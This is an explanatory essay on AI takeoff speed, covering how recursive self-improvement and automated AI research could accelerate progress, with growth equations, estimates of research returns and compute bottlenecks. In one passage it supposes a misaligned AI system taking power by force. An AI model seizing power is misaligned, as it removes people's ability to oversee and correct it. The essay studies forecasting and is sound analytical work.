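# How recursive self-improvement would change the speed of AI takeoff

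## What takeoff speed measures and what counts as recursive self-improvement

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them, and takeoff speed is the length of that period. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help more, could make it short. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it is now partly an everyday engineering practice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that research staff there delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems. Whether this will compress years of progress into months is harder to determine, and people who argue about it are often measuring different periods.

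### Three clocks

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes two speeds. The speed of capabilities is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level. The speed of impact is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, singles out a third speed between these two, which is how quickly physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots improves.

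The speed of capability gains can't be measured directly, so Davidson mostly uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. This interval starts well before AI matches experts in every domain and ends roughly where takeoff, as defined above, begins. Forecasts of the two are therefore not interchangeable, though both are called forecasts of takeoff speed.

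For industry, Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI takes over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in the physical technologies. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. The answer would be about one if AI barely changed the pace, and 100 if those fields made a century of progress every year.

Davidson measures the use of AI through world output, timing the rise from 5% annual growth to 20%, against a recent rate of about 3%. Output is a convenient measure, but its growth may speed up only long after the capabilities behind it appear. Output also depends on machines and buildings, not just thought. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay as they are.

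Different measures of takeoff speed can diverge because some work has to wait for physical processes and some does not. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Similarly, they note that AI could speed up vaccine design, but people must still manufacture and distribute the doses and give them to one recipient at a time.

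Suppose a developer's AI goes from expert level to far beyond it in six months, and by the end can drive any vehicle better than any person. Factories still have to build the sensors and the vehicles, which might take years. After that, regulators in each country have to allow the vehicles on the road, and owners have to replace cars that still work. If those obstacles take several decades to clear, widespread use will take decades even though the capability took only months to develop. Davidson allows for a similar delay for advanced AI in general, with regulation and safety concerns keeping it out of the economy and then receding slowly.

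Impact can also rise faster than capability, if each generation of AI reaches broad use with less delay than the one before. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system takes power by force. He considers the speed of impact more important than the speed of capability, and harder to forecast because more factors influence it.

### Fast and slow

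The best-known definitions of "fast" and "slow" takeoff measure speed differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he considers a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These categories are hard to apply. Cotra calls both endpoints "slippery", and it is difficult to specify how "super" an intelligence is without naming feats it should be able to achieve in the world.

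In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses world output, so it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if output doubles in one year before any four-year doubling is complete. The test depends on the order of these doublings and how abruptly growth accelerates, and it sets no limit on how long the whole transition takes.

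"Slow" in this sense is still very fast by the standards of economic history. Davidson calculated past doubling times from a long-run data set on world output, and the fastest doubling took 15 years. The growth rates below are calculated from the doubling times.

| Time for world output to double | Equivalent annual growth | Where it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 years | 3.7% | The doubling that ended in 2019 |
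| 15 years | 4.7% | The doubling that ended in 1977, the fastest so far |
| 8 years | 9.1% | An early stage of Christiano's slow takeoff |
| 4 years | 18.9% | The stage that makes a takeoff "slow" |
| 1 year | 100% | The stage that follows |

An example in the LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning a slow takeoff could give. In the example, AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, humans produce 100 units a year, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 units, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced just over 1 unit and the total was about 101. Output therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to make it a full doubling. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year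 doubling finished before the one-year doubling began, yet AI went from about 1% of world output to 75% within five years.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the takeoff is fast. The first one-year doubling of world output then comes when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125, and over the previous four years AI had added only about an eighth to world output. In this simple model, the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is about a tripling of AI output per year, so a takeoff can be very quick and still count as slow.

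Daniel Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory for earlier fast takeoffs. He looked for periods when output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4,000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. The other case lies between 10,000 and 4,000 BC and coincides with the beginning of agriculture, but it is less certain because the records are so sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, so it was slow by Christiano's standard. The estimates are shaky, but they suggest that a fast takeoff would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

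Davidson turns the test into a sliding scale by taking the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In 2023, his best guess was that the transition would include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) relays an objection to measuring takeoff speed by world output. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Governments could keep moderately capable AI, such as self-driving cars, out of use until far more capable systems exist. World output would then show no four-year doubling even if the technology had improved smoothly. This is a good objection to using output as a measure of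 capability, but it is no reason to think that capability itself would jump, which Yudkowsky argues for separately.

The labels "slow" and "fast" can therefore mislead, and a length of time with a stated start and end is more informative. The five-year transition in the worked example is slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. Cotra describes a "slow" view on which AI has to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it runs on before growth takes off. Even on that view, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. On the "fast" view she describes, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces, in months or even days, technologies that would have taken humans centuries.

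### When takeoff starts

Timelines are forecasts of when takeoff begins. They are easy to confuse with takeoff speed, and the two often appear together in public argument, but someone can expect human-level AI very soon and still expect the world to change slowly afterwards. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about catastrophic risk now hold this combination of views. She also notes that comparing such views can be misleading, because people with the shortest timelines tend to have a weaker kind of human-level AI in mind. Measuring from that earlier point makes takeoff look longer, even if every event happens on the same date.

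When takeoff starts and how fast it goes are separate questions, though the answer to one can bear on the other. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if it starts soon, partly because there are only a handful of leading laboratories now, so coordination should be easier than it will be later. Davidson argues that if the requirements for training human-level AI stay fixed, a faster takeoff implies a later start, because the systems that come before human level must be doing less to speed up their own development. Cotra says nearly the opposite, that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably expect a later start too. Both claims can hold, because Davidson keeps the difficulty of reaching human-level AI constant, while Cotra's remark makes sense if difficulty varies. If AI progress is hard, AI would reach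 human level late and also improve slowly from there.

### From helping researchers to building a successor

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly. The term applies whether humans still do almost all of the AI research, AI does all of it, or the split is somewhere in between. It includes both an AI system that modifies its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. It also applies regardless of the outcome, whether capabilities explode, progress runs at some multiple of its old pace, or the gains quickly fizzle out.

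That last part makes the definition useful because it leaves the outcome open. "Intelligence explosion" is a narrower term, which the survey *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines as AI developing more advanced AI, which in turn develops still more advanced AI, faster and better than the last time. A lot of recursive self-improvement could happen without an explosion of this kind, though every such explosion involves it.

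One way to place a system on Ord's scale is by its share of the work of creating a new AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines that OpenAI's programming assistant Codex does 1% of this work. More advanced systems might do 5% or 50%, and an AI that can do anything humans do could by definition do 100%.

The kind of work also matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. It also compares AI systems with employees gaining seniority. Junior employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced employees are given a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. An AI that autonomously designs its own successor would be at the far end of this progression.

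How automated a company's AI development appears depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. But people evidently still have a great deal to do even when AI writes most of the code. Chan and colleagues, also using Anthropic's figures, report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision.

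### The case of chip design

Computer chips are a hard case for such a broad definition. Better chips run better design tools, which help engineers design better chips. Ordinary design software is not AI, so strictly speaking this loop falls outside the definition. But if an AI system designs the chips its successors will run on, Ord counts that as one of the possible feedback loops of recursive self-improvement. The older loop has the same structure, and it ran for decades without producing an explosion. Computing improved exponentially, but sustaining that pace (Moore's Law) took ever more labour and capital.

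So we can't infer a fast takeoff from the existence of a loop alone. In Bostrom's formula, which *Superintelligence 6* also sets out, the rate of improvement equals the effort going into a problem divided by how strongly the problem resists it. Better design tools added to the effort, but each further improvement in chips also became harder to find. The tools also did only part of the work. If a tool does 1% of the work on a project, even a perfect, instantaneous version saves only about 1% of the time. A tool that does half the work can at most double the speed.

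In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled the chip loop that engineers have been running for decades, but with AI supplying all the labour behind Moore's Law, so that each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the number of doublings approaches infinity as the fourth year ends. Ord presents this as an instructive toy model that nobody should expect to come literally true, because chips have needed more labour with each generation, a factory can produce a new generation only so quickly, and physics sets an ultimate limit.

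Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI might differ from earlier technologies in how much it would contribute to producing its own next generation. They estimate that once AI can do all of AI research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated research workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that factor. It is less certain how much more a workforce of that size would discover, because the problems would also be getting harder.

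## When the feedback loop speeds progress up and when it fades

I. J. Good made the case for an intelligence explosion in two sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that some writers date to 1965. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People can build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
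2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one again, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step is fairly solid. People designed the first machine, so a machine that is much better at design than people should be able to improve on it, unless the first one is already close to the best possible. Good left the fourth step implicit, as Ord points out, but it only repeats the third. The conclusion is the weak point, because machines can keep getting better forever without anything like an explosion. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next is 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, yet none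 is more than about 21% better than the original. Or suppose each successor is 10% better than the one before but takes twice as long to design. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes 512 years.

So Good's argument also needs the premise that each gain makes the next one come sooner. It accounts for better AI speeding up research, but not for the remaining improvements getting harder to find. These two effects pull in opposite directions, as they do in chip design.

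The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented the second in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Drawing on that work, Chan and colleagues write that fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI. Researchers learned to remove duplicated text from web training data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Nobody can make either discovery again, and the next improvement of the same size will probably take more work.

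### The condition for acceleration

To compare the two effects, Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, gives one way to measure A. It sets A at 1 in a starting year. If the next year's models need only a third as much computing power to train to the same performance, A has risen to 3.

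E is effective research labour, the combined research work of humans and AI. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find.

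Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. If the research workforce stays constant and β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. Growth stays steady only if the workforce expands fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The chip industry kept its growth steady for decades by adding people and money.

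The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. When progress is steady, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. For example, doubling the effort yields two doublings of software quality if r is 2 and half a doubling if r is 0.5.

Once AI can do all of AI research, better software increases research labour, E, which creates the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues make E proportional to software quality, A, so doubling A doubles the effective workforce. This is most straightforward when the improvement reduces the computing power needed to run the AI. If a developer can run the same AI researcher on half the computing power, it can run twice as many on the hardware it already has.

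The assumption is less secure if the improvement is in training. More efficient training lets a developer build a more capable system with the same hardware, which provides better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that a system trained with twice the effective computing power is worth twice as many researchers, and they call this potentially questionable.

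If E is proportional to A, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software quality multiplies that growth rate by 2^λ, because the research workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, growth slows.

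The condition applies after full automation. While people still do an essential part of the work, doubling software quality less than doubles effective research labour, so the feedback is weaker and r has to be higher to produce the same acceleration.

### Nine doublings

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), or 2^0.39, which is about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

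The table compares this example with two illustrative cases that have the same first doubling but lower returns.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | about 2 weeks | about 17 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the same length | 4.5 months | about 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 15% longer | about 14 months | about 75 months |

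Nine doublings make software about 500 times better in every row. The cases would be hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes 3.4 months in the first case, 4.5 in the second and 5.2 in the third, and noisy measurements could easily hide a difference of a few weeks. By the ninth doubling, progress in the first case is more than 25 times as fast as in the third.

When r is below 1, growth can't run away after full automation, but the feedback still speeds progress up a lot. In the last row, AI progress slows to less than a third of its starting pace, yet software improves 500-fold in a little over six years with no additional people or hardware. With a fixed workforce and no feedback, the same improvement would take about 190 years under the same equation with β at 1.

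The 17-month figure also depends on more than r. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between them determines how quickly, and λ and β are hard to estimate separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each researcher became more productive when the others arrived. Models of this kind usually cap λ at 1. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data, though they hope that the ratio is more reliable than the separate estimates. If λ is 1 and β is reduced to keep r at 1.39, the nine doublings take about 21 months, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, but the precision of the 17-month figure is mostly an artefact of the inputs.

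### Estimates of r

The values in that example are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. Estimating r requires measures of research effort and of how much software improved as a result. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the papers published each year in the relevant field, using the OpenAlex database. They measured improvement using earlier estimates of how quickly algorithms in each field had become more efficient.

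Those earlier estimates give only an average rate of progress for each field. Many combinations of λ and β would fit a single average, so Ho and Whitfill used Bayesian inference. They began with a broad range of possible values, centred on ordinary exponential growth, and used the data to narrow it.

The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the ranges around them are wide. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which lies entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. If r were 0.38, progress would slow sharply after full automation, while at 2.71 it would speed up much more sharply than in the 17-month example.

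The estimates also share several possible sources of error. The most serious is probably that computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to researchers may have come from bigger experiments and training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which greatly outperforms older designs when training uses a lot of computing power but only slightly when it uses little. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of hardware would be roughly fixed, so r would be lower than the historical record suggests. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments matter to progress about as much as their share of research budgets implies, all of their estimates of r fall by two-thirds, to below 1.

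Counting papers is another source of error, and it could bias r in either direction. Useful ideas cross between fields. For example, the "residual connections" in language models owe a lot to work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. A broader count would include a lot of research that never helped language models. Because r depends on growth rates, leaving research out biases the estimate only if that research grew at a different rate from the rest. If it grew more slowly, the paper count overstates the growth in effort, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

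Other omissions point towards a higher r. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first and most general stage of training. They leave out gains from post-training, which refines the model, and from software that lets a model use tools, both of which have been important to recent progress. Treating every gain as equivalent to adding more researchers may also undervalue intelligence. Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring intelligence as the output would lower r.

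Existing estimates use the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the efficiency of inference, meaning the running of a model after training. Nobody knows whether research effort has the same returns in both, but the cost of running models has fallen quickly. Chan and colleagues cite work that found the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of that.

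Ho and Whitfill's second method uses the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 instead of counts of papers. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. They combined staff and computing power by weighting each by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which puts the computing share at 59%. Adjusting for equity and for staff who don't do research raises it to about 75%, and they used a middle value of 67%.

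These figures give an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress, which is disputed. A threefold improvement each year means that efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. Chan and colleagues start their example with a doubling time of 4.5 months. With that faster rate and the same inputs, r is about 1.6, which changes the prediction from fading to acceleration.

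Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which separates two kinds of improvement that r normally combines. Efficiency is how much research an AI system produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. In the standard equation, enough copies of a weak system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, at AI research.

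In Tadepalli's model, improvements in efficiency and capability cannot replace each other. If only efficiency improves, developers get ever more AI labour for the automated tasks but still have to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power is spread over more and more tasks. Progress accelerates in the long run only if the returns to research are above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

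Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The capability figure draws on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and 49% of the runs produced a software intelligence explosion. The 49% is not an overall forecast, because the model covers only how AI labour replaces human labour and ignores the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would block an explosion.

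The simulations are more informative about the sources of uncertainty. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the runs. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24%. But published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

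On this evidence, r could be above or below 1. Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but they come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, and correcting for that could bring them below 1. Ho and Whitfill argue that reworking the same historical data will not add much and that experiments would be more useful. They suggest, for example, randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and measuring how much innovation each group produces.

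### Improvement in generations

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain fed back into research instantly. In practice, a developer has to build a system, put it to work and then use the results to build the next one. Ord models each system as a separate generation. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel back. These steps are so short that a person hears a continuous howl, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

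The model tracks the gain in capability from each generation to the next and the generation time, which is how long one pass through the loop takes. Adding up the generation times gives the date each generation arrives.

Ord uses the model to work out two conditions that must hold for a mathematical singularity, where capability grows beyond every limit by a particular date. First, the generation times must shrink quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. This happens in Solomonoff's model of chip design, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. It doesn't happen if generations take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, because the total time increases without limit, so only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Second, the gains must add up to more than any fixed amount.

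Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and capability is multiplied by a much larger number each generation. Capability grows extremely fast but stays finite at every date. If the times shrink slightly faster, even small, diminishing gains produce a singularity, as long as their total has no limit.

| Gain in each generation | Time for each generation | Result |
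| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinks, with a limited total | Any | Capability levels off |
| Same percentage | Gets longer without limit | Growth slows down |
| Same amount | Fixed | Steady growth in a straight line |
| Same percentage | Fixed | Steady exponential growth |
| Rising percentage | Fixed | Growth keeps accelerating but stays finite |
| Same amount or more | Halves each time | Singularity |

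The fifth row is the most important addition to the earlier equation, which always leads to a singularity when r is above 1. When improvement comes in generations, growth can accelerate without a singularity. For example, if a new generation arrives every six months and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to six weeks. Each generation still takes six months, so capability can accelerate like this indefinitely without becoming infinite on any date. Ord regards accelerating growth without a singularity as the default outcome if the loop is strong enough to accelerate growth at all.

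This kind of growth is also possible when improvement is continuous, but only under narrow conditions. Ord's example is a population of AI researchers in which each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the population's size. The growth rate then keeps rising without a singularity. A small amount of duplicated work or a slight increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas would be enough to prevent this.

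Good's missing premise can therefore hold if each generation arrives sooner than the last or if each brings a larger proportional gain. Most of the potential for explosive growth comes from shorter generations. Ord suggests that regulators could require leading developers to report their generation times for the main stages of training.

He also warns against reading too much into a short run of measurements. If some measure of AI capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than an exponential, but continuing that pattern would not produce a singularity. Returns above 1 over some period are evidence that the loop could keep accelerating, but not proof, because returns may change as AI improves. Most current estimates of r are also close to 1, where small measurement errors can reverse the prediction.

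### Why growth cannot become infinite

In the 17-month example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If that pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models believes this would happen. The usual view is that the equations may describe part of the process well but will stop applying before the singularity.

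One reason is that research can't be divided among an unlimited number of workers. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a single company could run if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one human researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

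If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million overnight, the growth equation with λ at 1.40 would make progress about 400,000 times faster. A doubling of software quality that now takes 4.5 months would take 30 seconds. Even with λ at 1, it would take 20 minutes. Neither figure is believable, since many experiments take longer than 20 minutes to run. Chan and colleagues' example avoids the problem by starting from the current pace of progress, with no sudden jump in the workforce.

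Ho and Whitfill make the same criticism of the equation. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion the workforce could grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has tested the equation under those conditions. Researchers also have to make some discoveries in sequence, because each depends on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much a larger workforce can add. This version is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to estimate from data.

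Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to end the acceleration. In some loops, an AI system could rewrite the software around it, such as its tools and instructions, in seconds. But that changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Better AI might shorten each of these loops considerably without bringing any of them close to zero.

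Capability itself may also have a ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't reliably predict chaotic systems. The ceiling could be much lower than that, because neural networks may be far less capable than the best possible algorithms running on the same hardware, and the available data may not contain what a system needs to learn some skills. As AI approaches any such ceiling, r must fall below 1, but nobody knows how much AI can improve before that happens. For progress to become ten times faster in the 17-month example, r has to stay at 1.39 while software improves by a factor of nearly 400.

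A measurement can sometimes reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches just 100%. The system might still be unable to do many other things, and a different one might do the same work with much less computing power. Tadepalli estimates capability by the length of task that AI can complete, a measure with a similar weakness. That length could in principle become infinite for one kind of computer work while the same system remained worse than people at learning on the job.

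Combining these limits, Ord describes an explosion in phases. Capability first grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, then levels off as the room for improvement runs out. The speed of takeoff depends mainly on how steep the second exponential is and how long it lasts. Even if automated research ran ten times as fast as human research and never accelerated further, AI would make a decade of progress at the human pace every year.

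## What could slow the loop: experiments, unautomated tasks and time

In the growth equation, research labour alone drives progress, but in a real company ideas also have to go through experiments, training runs and any work that still needs people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into links. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help developers find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities.

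Suppose β is 1, so that without any feedback each doubling of software quality would halve the growth rate. The loop's strength must then be above 1 for acceleration to be self-sustaining, meaning that progress speeds up with no additional human researchers or hardware. If the strength is 1.4 and a shortage of experiments weakens one link by a third, the strength falls to about 0.93 and progress slows down, unless another link becomes strong enough to compensate.

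### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually test an idea by training models with it, which takes computing power. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour would quickly outgrow the fixed stock of hardware. The extra labour could partly make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. But if the important ideas still need large tests, researchers would have to wait for computing power to run them.

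Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is close to zero, the inputs are like bicycle frames and wheels, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research:

F = [γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

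F is research output, K is experiment compute, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table gives the results for fixed compute and equal weights on the two inputs.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if labour rises 10-fold | Output if labour rises 1,000-fold | Condition for lasting acceleration after full automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
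| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | Ideas get easier to find |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | r above 2 |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 266-fold | r above 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, adding labour can never more than double output, and the first tenfold increase in labour provides most of that gain. If the elasticity is 2, a thousandfold increase in labour raises output 266-fold.

The last column follows from conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive. If σ is above 1, r still only has to exceed 1 when compute is fixed. If σ is exactly 1, growth in AI labour counts only in proportion to labour's weight, so r has to exceed 2 when the weights are equal. Ho and Whitfill made the same correction with a weight of two-thirds on compute, which brought all their estimates of r below 1.

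If σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps research output, however much labour there is. Growth can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because it would mean a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

There is little evidence on the actual value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate for AI research, though Epoch adds that inputs often complement each other in the rest of the economy. Whitfill and Wu then made what they describe as the first empirical estimate. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

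Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. If companies buy a lot more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, they can probably substitute one for the other easily. Their estimate of σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee that goes with a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

Two ways of estimating the elasticity gave opposite results. The first treats any unit of research compute as equally useful and gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), well within the range where an explosion is possible. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest training runs, and gives −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless the number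 of large experiments also grows.

Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet it took up a growing share of spending, as it should if companies can easily replace labour with compute. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on compute even as it became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace it with labour.

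The data are too weak to choose between these explanations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs in the second estimate. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

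The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across several checks, but one alternative method of calculating these prices reduces the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. This is just below the threshold of 1, so in theory the acceleration could not last, though it could still be large. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.89, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research output about 16-fold. Whitfill has also pointed out that the elasticity may change over time, so progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down when the elasticity falls below 1.

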